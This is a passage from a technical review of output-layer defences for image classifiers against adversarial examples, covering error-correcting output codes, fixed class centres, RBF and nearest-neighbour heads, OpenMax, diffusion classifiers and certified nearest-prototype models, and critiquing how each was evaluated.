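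The methods can still increase the number of queries an attack needs. Chen and colleagues report that score-based attacks can halve the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network within 100 queries at a budget of 8/255, whereas label-only attacks need thousands of queries to reach a substantial success rate. A defence that forces attackers to switch to label-only attacks may therefore multiply the queries they need by ten or more. This helps if the service charges for queries, limits their number or watches for suspicious series of similar images, but it is of little use against an attacker with plenty of time and unlimited access.

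Transfer attacks need few queries to the target, because the attacker searches on a substitute network and uses the target only to check the result. Chen and colleagues exclude these attacks, arguing that they require access to the target's training data and that such access is unrealistic. That may be true for a private dataset, but an attacker can often collect similar images, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images used in these experiments are public. An adversarially trained network also resists label-only and transfer attacks, because its decisions themselves are more robust.

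## Output layers that give each class a long code

Unlike hiding the scores, error-correcting output codes change how the network reaches a decision. An ordinary head has one output per class. With a code, each class has a codeword, a long string of plus and minus signs, and the network has one output for each sign. Each output predicts which of two groups the input's class belongs to, such as "cat, dog or truck" or the rest. The head then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the string of predictions, so a few wrong predictions need not change the result. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, trace the method to work by Dietterich and Bakiri in the early 1990s, long before anyone used it against adversarial examples.

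### How a code corrects errors

The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair of codewords is at least *d* apart, the nearest codeword is still the right one after up to (*d* − 1)/2 wrong outputs, rounded down. With one output per class, each codeword has a single "yes", so any two codewords differ in only two positions and the head cannot correct even one error.

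Hadamard codes do much better. Sylvester's construction starts from a single plus sign and repeatedly doubles the list of codewords. Each doubling replaces every codeword *w* with two longer ones: *w* followed by *w*, and *w* followed by *w* with its signs reversed. After four doublings there are 16 codewords of 16 signs, and any two differ in exactly 8 positions, so the head can correct three errors. The table shows two of these codewords and a string of outputs for a photograph of a cat, with errors in the third, fourth and fifth positions.

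| | Signs | Distance from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | + − − + + − − + + − − + + − − + | 3 |
| Dog | + − + − − + − + + − + − − + − + | 5 |
| Outputs | + − + − − − − + + − − + + − − + | |

The answer is still "cat". If the sixth output were also wrong, the two classes would tie, and a fifth error in a position where the two codewords differ would change the answer to "dog".

Real outputs are numbers and not signs. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, pass each logit *z*ⱼ through tanh, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and score class *k* by

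*s*ₖ = Σⱼ *C*ₖⱼ tanh(*z*ⱼ)

where *C*ₖⱼ is the *j*th sign of the class's codeword. If the outputs match the cat codeword exactly, "cat" scores 16 and every other class scores 0. Each complete flip in a position where cat and dog differ takes 2 from the cat score and adds 2 to the dog score, which gives the tie at 8 after four flips. Apart from the tanh, this is a linear head with weights fixed in advance at +1 or −1. The tanh matters because it limits each output to one vote. Without it, one very large logit could outweigh all the others.

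### Errors that arrive together

Error-correcting codes come from communications engineering, where random noise corrupts a signal. If each of the 16 outputs is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, four or more are wrong at once only about 0.7% of the time. But if all 16 always go wrong together, the head is wrong 5% of the time and the code doesn't help. Verma and Swami concede in a footnote that adversarial changes are not random, but still expect the code to help.

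A repetition code shows the problem. If a network tells cats from dogs with one output, and that output is copied 16 times, the two codewords differ in 16 positions, so in theory the head can correct seven errors. But any picture that flips one copy flips them all. Copying makes both the distance between the codewords and the network's stretch four times larger, so the guarantee, *r*/*L*, stays the same. Verma and Swami argue that well-separated codewords force the attacker to make larger changes to the picture. This holds only if the stretch stays about the same, which they say they observed on several datasets.

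Even if the outputs were completely independent, robustness would grow more slowly than the number of errors the code can correct. Suppose that each output is roughly linear in the pixels, that all outputs are equally hard to flip, and that their gradients are perpendicular. An attacker who wants to flip *k* outputs then adds *k* perpendicular changes, whose total l2 length is √*k* times the length of one. Flipping four outputs, for example, takes only twice the change needed to flip one. It takes less if the gradients partly line up, which is likely when the outputs share a feature extractor, because one disturbed feature affects them all.

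The outputs can also overlap. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and Verma and Swami use the first ten rows of a 16-row Hadamard matrix. If the matrix comes from Sylvester's construction, the first output is a plus for every class, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Each output from the ninth onward matches the output eight places earlier for the first eight classes and is its opposite for the last two. The eight outputs that separate cat from dog in the table are therefore four pairs of near-duplicates. An attacker who flips one output in each of two pairs may well flip the other two as well, which is enough to produce a tie. Verma and Swami left the correlation between columns for later work.

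### The first test and why it misled

To keep errors from spreading between outputs, Verma and Swami split the code among four networks that share no weights, each producing a quarter of the outputs. They did not adversarially train any of their own networks. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 against PGD with full knowledge of the model.

| Output layer | Separate networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
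|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one output per class | 1 | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit code | 1 | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Logistic outputs, one per class | 2 | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code | 4 | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code | 4 | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code | 4 | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Softmax with adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 1 | 87.1% | 47.0% |

In a single network, the code added less than three points, as one would expect if shared features make the outputs fail together. With four networks, the code appeared to beat adversarial training without reducing clean accuracy. Verma and Swami ruled out gradient masking because accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

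Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at an l∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can do better than chance on such pictures, so the attack must have failed to find them. The cause was in Verma and Swami's released code, which squashed each logit, took the logarithm of the result, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. This chain is so numerically unstable that the gradients become unreliable.

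Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the first logarithm when computing the attack, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. This reduced accuracy to below 20% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from different random points, and accepted an adversarial example from any step of PGD. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

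Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tried the harder task of forcing a chosen wrong class. Their attack works on the individual outputs rather than the class scores. If *t*ᵢ is the *i*th sign of the target's codeword, the product *t*ᵢ*z*ᵢ is positive when output *i* agrees with the target. The attack raises the smallest of these products while keeping the change to the picture small, so each step works on the output that disagrees most. Their network had one branch per output, with the first six layers shared. They attacked 300 pictures from each dataset, including GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. The table gives the success rates at their strongest settings.

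| Dataset | Code length | Zhang and colleagues' attack on the code | Carlini-Wagner on the code | Carlini-Wagner on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 32 | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | 16 | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78% |

The traffic-sign results show how much an evaluation depends on the attack's loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a low success rate even when adapted to the code's class scores, which made the 32-bit code look strong, but an attack on the outputs themselves nearly always succeeded.

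The code made attacks somewhat harder. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios that Zhang and colleagues report, the attacker's changes were about 20% larger than those for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 40% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on GTSRB. The comparisons are rough because the attacks and success rates differ, but the increases are much smaller than the doubling that four independent outputs would give.

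A second claimed advantage was that the code assigns low probabilities to adversarial examples, which would make them easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage by requiring the attack to reach a wider margin. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the target class rose from 0.546 to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that the network gave to the correct class of unaltered images. The attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, and the changes to the images became about 40% larger. This result matters for later work that uses the code's redundancy to detect disturbances, such as *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026), which builds Hadamard codes into networks that locate objects or label every pixel. An attack whose output closely matches a wrong codeword would be hard to detect this way.

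### A separate network for every output

Philippon and Gagné trained a complete network for each output to keep the outputs independent. They compared this design with two others, in which groups of two or four outputs shared most of their layers. They chose the codewords at random but rejected sets in which two codewords were too close or two outputs divided the classes in nearly the same way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, under their strongest l∞ attack at a budget of 0.031.

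| Code length | Four outputs share an extractor | Two outputs share an extractor | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

An ensemble of 16 ordinary networks, each trained on all ten classes, had an accuracy of 0.0%, so using separate networks is not enough by itself, and the variety of questions seems to matter. Philippon and Gagné also counted how many outputs were wrong after an attack. With shared extractors, the most common count equalled the full distance between codewords, so the attack had typically turned the outputs into another class's codeword. With separate networks, the counts varied more, and many were near the minimum needed for an error.

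Longer codes did not improve robustness, although a 64-bit code whose codewords differ in 32 bits can correct 15 errors. If the outputs were independent, moving from 16 to 64 bits would double the change an attacker needs to make. Philippon and Gagné attribute the result to the limited number of different ways to split ten classes into two groups. With 16 bits, they could require any two outputs to disagree on at least three classes, but with 64 bits they could require disagreement on only one.

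Their attacks were much better than the original ones. They included PGD with 200 steps on both cross-entropy and the margin loss, versions with the tanh removed, and the Carlini-Wagner attack in l2. Accuracy fell to about zero at a budget of 0.08, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. Still, 26.4% is probably too high. Keeping the last successful image from each PGD run instead of the final one had lowered the figure from 41.1%, so the search was not ending on its best result. The attacks were also untargeted, whereas Tramèr and colleagues strengthened their attack considerably by targeting every wrong class from several starting points.

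Adversarial training raised the 16-bit version's accuracy under attack to 41.6%, with 80.7% on clean images, when each network trained on adversarial examples made for it alone. Using more attack steps during training raised accuracy under attack to 44.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.2%. Training on examples made for the whole ensemble gave at most 36.4% under attack, perhaps because such examples need to fool only some of the networks, and the others learn little from them. Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train an ordinary network of the same design for comparison. Madry and colleagues' single network, though large, is about as accurate under AutoAttack and more accurate on clean images, so there is no evidence yet that the code adds anything to adversarial training.

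### Diversified outputs in one network

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to obtain variety more efficiently by searching for codes whose codewords are far apart and whose outputs split the classes in different ways. In their example of a bad code, one output assigns one value to class 0 and the opposite value to classes 1 and 2, and another output swaps the two values. These outputs differ in every position but split the classes the same way, so an attack that fools one will fool the other.

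Their 30 outputs share most of a 20-layer network, have separate parameters only near the end, and then share a final linear layer. A diversity term in the training loss is meant to make the outputs rely on different features. Because the last layer is shared, however, the term only rewards uncertain answers, which Song and colleagues note amounts to label smoothing.

They removed the unstable logarithm and attacked with the margin loss, as Tramèr and colleagues had advised. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.04, their network kept 71.6% accuracy under PGD, and Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble kept 63.1%. But Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of Verma and Swami's defence to below 5% with a smaller budget, so the attack used here was evidently far too weak, which casts doubt on the 71.6% as well.

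Their experiments with adversarial training give another reason for caution. In these, PGD with 200 steps and a budget of only 0.03 reduced the accuracy of the same 30-output network to 59.6%. Any perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so the true robust accuracy at 0.04 cannot be much above 59.6%, whatever the other experiment found. In this test, adversarial training raised the coded network's accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained network without a code. The 17.5-point gap would be impressive if it held under a stronger attack.

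The diversity term is also suspect. In a version with ten outputs, it raised accuracy under PGD from 17.0% to 41.2%. Label smoothing is closely related to logit squeezing, which Mosbach and colleagues found to obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the network robust. Slightly better evidence comes from 392 altered traffic signs that other researchers had made for a different network. The coded network recognised 79.6% of them, and an ordinary one recognised 48.2%. The test does not depend on the defended network's gradients, but the attackers knew nothing of the defence.

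Song and colleagues disagree with Philippon and Gagné about whether outputs should share layers. When Song and colleagues removed the sharing, their network's accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 51.1%. They attribute this to overfitting, since the number of parameters rose from about half a million to over eight million, and clean accuracy also fell from 85.1% to 79.2%. Philippon and Gagné's result that sharing is harmful is more credible, because the PGD attack was weak.

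### Learned codewords

In *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025), the network learns its own code. Training begins with contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. A penalty discourages any two entries of the output from varying together. The codeword of a class is the average output for labelled pictures of that class. One version keeps these codewords fixed, another updates them throughout the rest of training, and a third trains a new network to match the finished codewords.

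The third version was the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 14.51% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. On traffic signs it reached 12.96%, but its clean accuracy was 57.85%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Chou and Chen tested the networks against FGSM and PGD without stating a perturbation budget, and they did not design an attack for the learned code. They also did not use adversarial training, which they suggest as a next step. Even without a stronger attack, these robust accuracies are far below what adversarial training achieves.

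The decision rule is also similar to that of an ordinary linear head. A fully connected layer produces the code, and the head compares this output with each codeword by the cosine of the angle between them. The length of the output vector is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class wins. If there is no squashing function between the layer and the comparison, multiplying the layer's weights by the normalised codewords gives a plain linear head that makes the same decisions. Any added robustness would then come from the features.

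### Class centres fixed in advance

A codeword can also serve directly as a target for the feature vector. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each class a centre μ that, unlike a learned prototype, stays fixed. The network is trained to minimise half the squared distance ‖*h* − μ‖² between a picture's features *h* and its class's centre, and at test time it predicts the class with the nearest centre. The centres come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) and are called Max-Mahalanobis centres because they lie as far apart as possible for vectors of a given length. For ten classes, every pair is 1.49 times that length apart. Hadamard codewords, which are perpendicular, are 1.41 times their length apart, so the two arrangements are nearly the same.

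The change addresses a problem with training on softmax cross-entropy. A network can keep lowering this loss by pushing the features further out, which Pang and colleagues show tends to scatter them thinly. Robust learning seems to need more training examples than ordinary learning, so they hoped that packing each class tightly around a centre would provide enough examples in the regions of feature space that matter. They reported markedly better robustness, even under attacks adapted to the new loss, with little extra computation.

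With one centre per class and a common scale, the nearest-centre rule is equivalent to a linear head, by the same algebra as for Wang's distance head. Pang and colleagues also write out this equivalence. Moving the centres further apart does not ensure robustness, because the network then has to amplify differences between inputs more to reach them.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence had mainly interfered with the attack's loss function. The logits here are negative distances, and the largest was usually near 0 while the others were near −200, a gap large enough to saturate the softmax, as in defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance between the features and the centre of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation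 budget of 0.031. The features of unmodified images formed tight clusters, but small changes to the pixels could move almost any image from one cluster to another.

The same attack applies to a codebook drawn at random and trained with squared error. Two random strings of 16 signs differ in 8 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so some pairs may be close. Two strings of 1,024 signs differ in 512 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so their spacing is nearly as even as in a Hadamard code. Long random codewords are therefore well-separated fixed centres, and picking the nearest one is again a linear rule, so the attacker needs only to replace μ with the codeword of a wrong class. Even using a whole picture of the class as the label does not by itself stop the extractor from amplifying small changes in the input.

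## Output layers that classify by distance

Hadamard codewords and Max-Mahalanobis centres are points that a designer places in feature space before training. Other heads learn their points from the data or store the features of training images. With one point per class and plain l2 distance, the choice between classes is still linear, as the algebra for Wang's head showed. But the distances also show whether the features resemble any class at all, whereas a linear head's scores only rank the classes.

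In the cat example, the photograph's features, (2, 1), lie 1.44 from the stored cat point. Multiplying them by ten raised the linear head's confidence in "cat" to 99.3%, although it moves them 21.6 away from that point. A head that gives no answer when the nearest stored point is more than, say, 3 away would accept the photograph and reject the enlarged features.

Every threshold for refusing inputs also turns away some ordinary images. Refusals make robust accuracy harder to interpret too, because they stop some attacks but not others. If an attacker wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit, a refusal defeats the attack, but an attacker who only wants the car not to recognize the sign succeeds whenever the classifier refuses.

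### Radial basis function heads

A radial basis function (RBF) unit scores an input *h* only by its distance from a centre *c*, for example as exp(−‖*h* − *c*‖²). Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on MNIST, and its confidence in its errors under FGSM was so low that a confidence threshold would probably have caught most of them. However, FGSM was not designed to raise that confidence, and a shallow network has no deep feature extractor to amplify the attacker's changes.

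Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, put RBF units on a deep extractor. The idea goes back to LeNet-5, a digit recogniser from 1998 whose class centres were small pictures of the characters, made of +1s and −1s. Later networks replaced this head with softmax, partly because it was hard to train without the gradients vanishing. In the newer version, the distance to class *k* is

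*d*ₖ = ‖*A*ₖᵀ*h* + *b*ₖ‖ₚᵖ

where the matrix *A*ₖ and the vector *b*ₖ are learned separately for each class. The head picks the class with the smallest *d*ₖ and refuses if even that exceeds a threshold *T*. Since each class has its own matrix, the boundaries can curve. The training loss is *d*ₖ for the correct class plus max(0, λ − *d*ⱼ) for every wrong class *j*, which pulls the correct distance towards zero and pushes the others beyond λ.

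Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that such a head makes the class regions finite, but this is not quite true of their most accurate version. It has ten features, which *A*ₖ reduces to two numbers, so the features can change along at least eight dimensions without affecting *d*ₖ. The accepted region for a class is therefore unbounded along those dimensions.

On MNIST, the RBF network had 99.22% clean accuracy without refusals, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network with the same extractor. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set thresholds that lowered clean accuracy to 98% or 95% and attacked 100 test images with the default settings of an attack library. The table gives the average number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the attacks reached per image.

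| Head | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.06% | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| RBF, loose threshold | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| RBF, strict threshold | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| RBF, strict threshold, trained on noisy images | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

These numbers are weak evidence. The iterated attack reached fewer classes than the single-step one on the ordinary network, which suggests that its default settings were unsuitable. Untargeted attacks mostly ended in a refusal, but they only lowered the score of the correct class, which is a poor strategy against a head that can refuse. A better attack would reduce the distance to one wrong class until it fell below *T*.

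The strongest attack tested was L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that makes the network predict a chosen class. Converted to l2 lengths, its successful changes averaged 1.4 for the ordinary network and 2.0 for the RBF network with the loose threshold. When both networks had trained on noisy images, the averages were 2.1 and 3.2. The attack needed changes roughly 50% larger against the RBF network, and some of the altered digits began to look like the target digit. L-BFGS also overcame the RBF network's ability to refuse inputs. Starting from images of pure noise, it needed an average change of 1.1 to make the RBF network accept one as a digit, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary network.

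### When the exponential flattens the gradient

RBF scores can mask gradients just as a saturated softmax does. Suppose a class's score is exp(−*d*²) and the features lie at a distance *d* = 10 from its centre. The score is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and its slope with respect to *d* is about −7 × 10⁻⁴³. Both are so close to the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic that the computer stores them with very little precision. At a distance of 10.2, the score is rounded to exactly zero. An attack that follows the score's gradient then gets no direction towards the class, even though moving straight towards the centre would still shorten the distance just as quickly.

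The margin λ was 550 in most of Habib Zadeh and colleagues' experiments. If an attack exponentiates the negative of a distance this large, it gets about 10⁻²³⁹, far below what 32-bit arithmetic can store. The attacker can avoid this problem by using the distances themselves or, equivalently, the logarithms of the scores. Dividing the scores by their sum, as softmax does, does not help. If the squared distances to two centres are 1 and 101, the probability of the nearer class falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, which is how the Max-Mahalanobis defence obstructed attacks.

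A polynomial score avoids the flat region. At a distance of 10, 1/*d*² is 0.01 and its slope is −0.002, which a gradient method can easily follow. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) replaces softmax with a polynomial function and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. In the attack setting that lowered accuracy most for both versions, accuracy was 18.11% with the polynomial and 4.83% with softmax. The paper tested only FGSM and a ten-step iterated version of it, so the results do not show how much of the gain would remain under AutoAttack.

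### Votes among stored training images

A nearest-neighbour head stores the features of the training images and lets those closest to the input vote. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, hold such a vote at every layer of the network. For each layer, they find the *k* = 75 training images whose representations are closest to the input's. For each candidate class *j*, they count the neighbours with a different label:

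α(*x*, *j*) = Σ over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not *j*

For each class *j*, the classifier counts the neighbours, across all layers, whose label is not *j*. It compares this count with the counts for held-out calibration images and their correct labels. The support for class *j* is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high. The classifier picks the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility. For example, suppose four layers give 300 neighbours in total, and 40 of them have a label other than "6". If 30 of 750 calibration images have a count of 40 or more, the credibility of "6" is 30/750, or 0.04.

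The method relies on adversarial changes growing from layer to layer. An altered image of a cat should still have cats as its neighbours in the early layers, which would conflict with a vote for "dog" in later layers. On traffic signs, softmax often gave FGSM examples more than 90% confidence, while the method mostly gave them credibility scores below 0.5.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which alters an image until its first-layer representation resembles that of a chosen image from another class. It fooled the classifier on 19.6% of MNIST images at an l∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They played down these successes because many of the altered images looked ambiguous to a person.

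Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that this attack asks for more than it needs. The attacker does not have to imitate one particular image, only to win enough votes. The difficulty is that a vote is all or nothing. A training image counts if it is among the nearest 75 and otherwise does not, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They replaced this step with a sigmoid σ and minimised

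Σᵢ Σ_λ *w*ᵢ σ(‖*f*_λ(*x*ᵢ) − *f*_λ(*x* + δ)‖ − η_λ)

where *f*_λ is the output of layer λ, *x*ᵢ is a training image, and η_λ is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour in that layer. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1 for images of the target class and −1 for images of the original class. The attack therefore pulls the input towards images of the target class, and the pull fades once they are close enough to vote. The table gives their results on MNIST.

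| Attack | Accuracy | Average l2 change | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Imitating one image, l∞ budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Winning votes, l∞ budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Winning votes, small l2 changes | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Winning votes, larger l2 changes | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At an l∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was zero. The credibility score was still somewhat useful as a detector. Refusing every input with a credibility below 0.1 caught 72% of the successful adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 57% at 0.3. But it lowered clean accuracy to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and the attack was not designed to raise credibility. The last row of the table suggests that an attacker with a larger budget could easily raise it. *AdvKnn* (2019) gets around the missing gradient in another way, using a small differentiable network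 block that approximates the neighbours' votes and works with existing gradient attacks.

In 2018, Bao Wang and colleagues proposed a related output layer that interpolates between the labels of stored images. In its simplest form, the score of a class is a weighted average over the stored images,

*u*ₖ(*h*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢₖ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where *y*ᵢₖ is 1 if stored image *i* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and σ is now a length that sets how quickly the weights decay. The full method solves a system of linear equations, so the images in a batch also influence one another.

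Dividing by the total weight hides how small the weights are, which would otherwise be a natural reason to reject an input. The layer can therefore give a class a score near 1 even when the input resembles no stored image. For example, if the only two stored images lie at squared distances of 100 and 110 and σ = 1, both weights are tiny, but the class of the nearer image scores 0.99995. The formula is also smooth, so a white-box attacker can differentiate it as long as the weights do not round to zero.

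### OpenMax

OpenMax adds refusal to a trained network without retraining it. Bendale and Boult designed it for inputs from unknown classes, and it works on the logits. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, describe how it represents each class by the average logit vector of its correctly classified training images. At test time, it measures how far the input's logit vector lies from each class average. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), it then uses a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to recalibrate the logits and add one for "unknown". If ωₖ is the share of its logit that class *k* keeps, the new logits are

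*z*ₖ′ = ωₖ*z*ₖ and *z*₀′ = Σₖ (1 − ωₖ)*z*ₖ

where class 0 stands for "unknown". The further the input is from a class average, the smaller ωₖ becomes. A softmax over all the new logits gives the probabilities.

The cat photograph had logits of 2.5 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and −1.5 for "truck". Suppose its logit vector lies unusually far from the averages for "cat" and "dog", so OpenMax keeps only 0.4 of the "cat" logit and 0.5 of the "dog" logit, but all of the "truck" logit. "Cat" and "dog" both fall to 1.0. The amounts removed, 1.5 and 1.0, are added to give "unknown" a score of 2.5. This is the highest score, so OpenMax rejects the photograph.

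Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax made ImageNet networks more robust, because it either classified adversarial images correctly or labelled them "unknown". However, they had made those images to fool the ordinary softmax network, so the attack was not designed to fool OpenMax.

Rozsa and colleagues built an attack that moves an input's logit vector *z* towards any chosen target *t* by repeatedly following the gradient of ½‖*t* − *z*‖² with respect to the pixels. They tried it on eight photographs and four unrecognisable images, two of them random noise, and aimed at every other ImageNet class in turn. When the target was an extreme logit vector, with 100 for the target class and −100 for all the others, the attack succeeded against softmax in 99.0% to 100% of attempts, depending on the image, but against OpenMax in only 64.5% to 91.0%. When the target was the class's average logit vector,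 which OpenMax itself uses to recognise the class, the attack succeeded against OpenMax in 94.7% to 100% of attempts, including about 95% for the random noise, and the changes were just as hard to see.

OpenMax therefore stops attacks that produce extreme logit vectors, because these are far from every class average. An attack that aims at a class average instead produces logits that look typical of that class. The test used only twelve images, but each had about a thousand targets, and aiming at the class average nearly always worked for every image. As the survey notes, OpenMax does not improve the features, so if small pixel changes could already move an image to another class's average, they still can.

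### Comparing how well each class explains the input

A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like. It estimates *p*(*x*|*k*), how likely the input would be if it came from class *k*, and applies Bayes' rule:

*p*(*k*|*x*) = *p*(*x*|*k*)*p*(*k*) / Σⱼ *p*(*x*|*j*)*p*(*j*)

If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest *p*(*x*|*k*), the likelihood of the input *x* given class *k*. In the simplest case, this becomes a distance rule. When the features *h* of each class form a round Gaussian cloud of the same width *s* around a centre *c*ₖ, the logarithm of *p*(*h*|*k*) is −‖*h* − *c*ₖ‖²/(2*s*²) plus a constant, so the most probable class is the one with the nearest centre. A generative classifier can also reject an input that is unlikely under every class, but it has to base this on *p*(*x*|*k*). The class probabilities *p*(*k*|*x*)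 can't be used because Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes, so they add up to one even when every *p*(*x*|*k*) is small.

Recent versions use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion classifier adds random noise *n* to the input and asks the model to predict that noise on the assumption that the picture shows class *k*. The class score is

*s*ₖ(*x*) = −average over *t* and *n* of ‖*n* − *n*_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*, *k*)‖²

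where *x*ₜ is the input with noise of strength *t* added and *n*_θ is the model's prediction. With suitable weights for the different noise levels, this score approximates a lower bound on the logarithm of *p*(*x*|*k*), up to a constant. If the picture shows a cat, the model should predict the noise best when told "cat".

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists adversarial robustness among the reported advantages of such classifiers, along with errors that resemble people's. Testing this robustness takes a lot of computation. With ten classes and 100 noise samples, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the model, and a 200-step attack that uses the full score takes 200,000 runs, each with a gradient computation. Because the noise is random, the attack also needs expectation over transformation. An evaluator who uses few samples or few steps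 to save time may mistake a noisy gradient for robustness.

The 2026 paper instead adds synthetic images and internal representations from diffusion models to adversarial training, and the finished classifier needs no more compute to run than usual.

### A guarantee from two distances

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more labelled points per class, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the closest one. Unlike the other heads in this family, it comes with a simple proof of robustness. Suppose an input lies at a distance of 2 from the nearest prototype of the correct class and 6 from the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker who moves the input by *r* can increase the first distance to at most 2 + *r* and reduce the second to at least 6 − *r*. The answer cannot change as long as 2 + *r* < 6 − *r*, which means *r* < 2. In general, with *d*⁺ for the nearest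 correct prototype and *d*⁻ for the nearest wrong one, the classifier tolerates every change smaller than

(*d*⁻ − *d*⁺) / 2

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved this for a broad family of distances that includes the l2 and l∞ norms. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that it holds for any distance that is symmetric, never negative, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. Once the classifier has found the two distances, the guarantee takes almost no further computation.

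The true tolerance may be much greater. For l2 distances and two prototypes a distance *D* apart, the boundary lies exactly

((*d*⁻)² − (*d*⁺)²) / 2*D*

from the input. If the input lies on the line between the prototypes, then *D* = 8 and the distance is 32/16 = 2, the same as the guarantee. If both prototypes lie in the same direction from the input, then *D* = 4 and the distance is 4. In the cat example, the distances to the cat and dog points are 1.444 and 1.608, so the half-difference guarantees only 0.08, although the boundary is 0.71 away. The guarantee is this weak because the two points are close together and both are far from the photograph's features.

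The guarantee applies only in the space where the prototypes lie. If they are images, a guarantee of 2 covers pixel changes of size up to 2. If they are feature vectors, it covers changes to the features, and must be divided by the extractor's Lipschitz constant *L* to give a guarantee in pixel space. With *L* = 50, a guarantee of 2 in feature space becomes 0.04 in pixel space. The size of the guarantee also depends on the norm. For CIFAR-10 images, an l2 guarantee of 2 in pixel space ensures an l∞ tolerance of only 2/√3,072, or about 9/255.

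### How strong the guarantee is in practice

Saralajew and colleagues trained prototypes that were images. Their main loss was (*d*⁺ − *d*⁻)/(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻), which rewards a large gap between the two distances. For comparison, they trained a second model with the cross-entropy loss on a softmax over squared distances, which amounts to a small generative classifier with a Gaussian distribution around each prototype. The table gives their l∞ results as accuracies.

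| Data and budget | Training loss | Clean | Under PGD | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Distance gap | 96.34% | 83.61% | 79.42% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Cross-entropy | 98.30% | 0.00% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distance gap | 40.65% | 20.46% | 20.38% |
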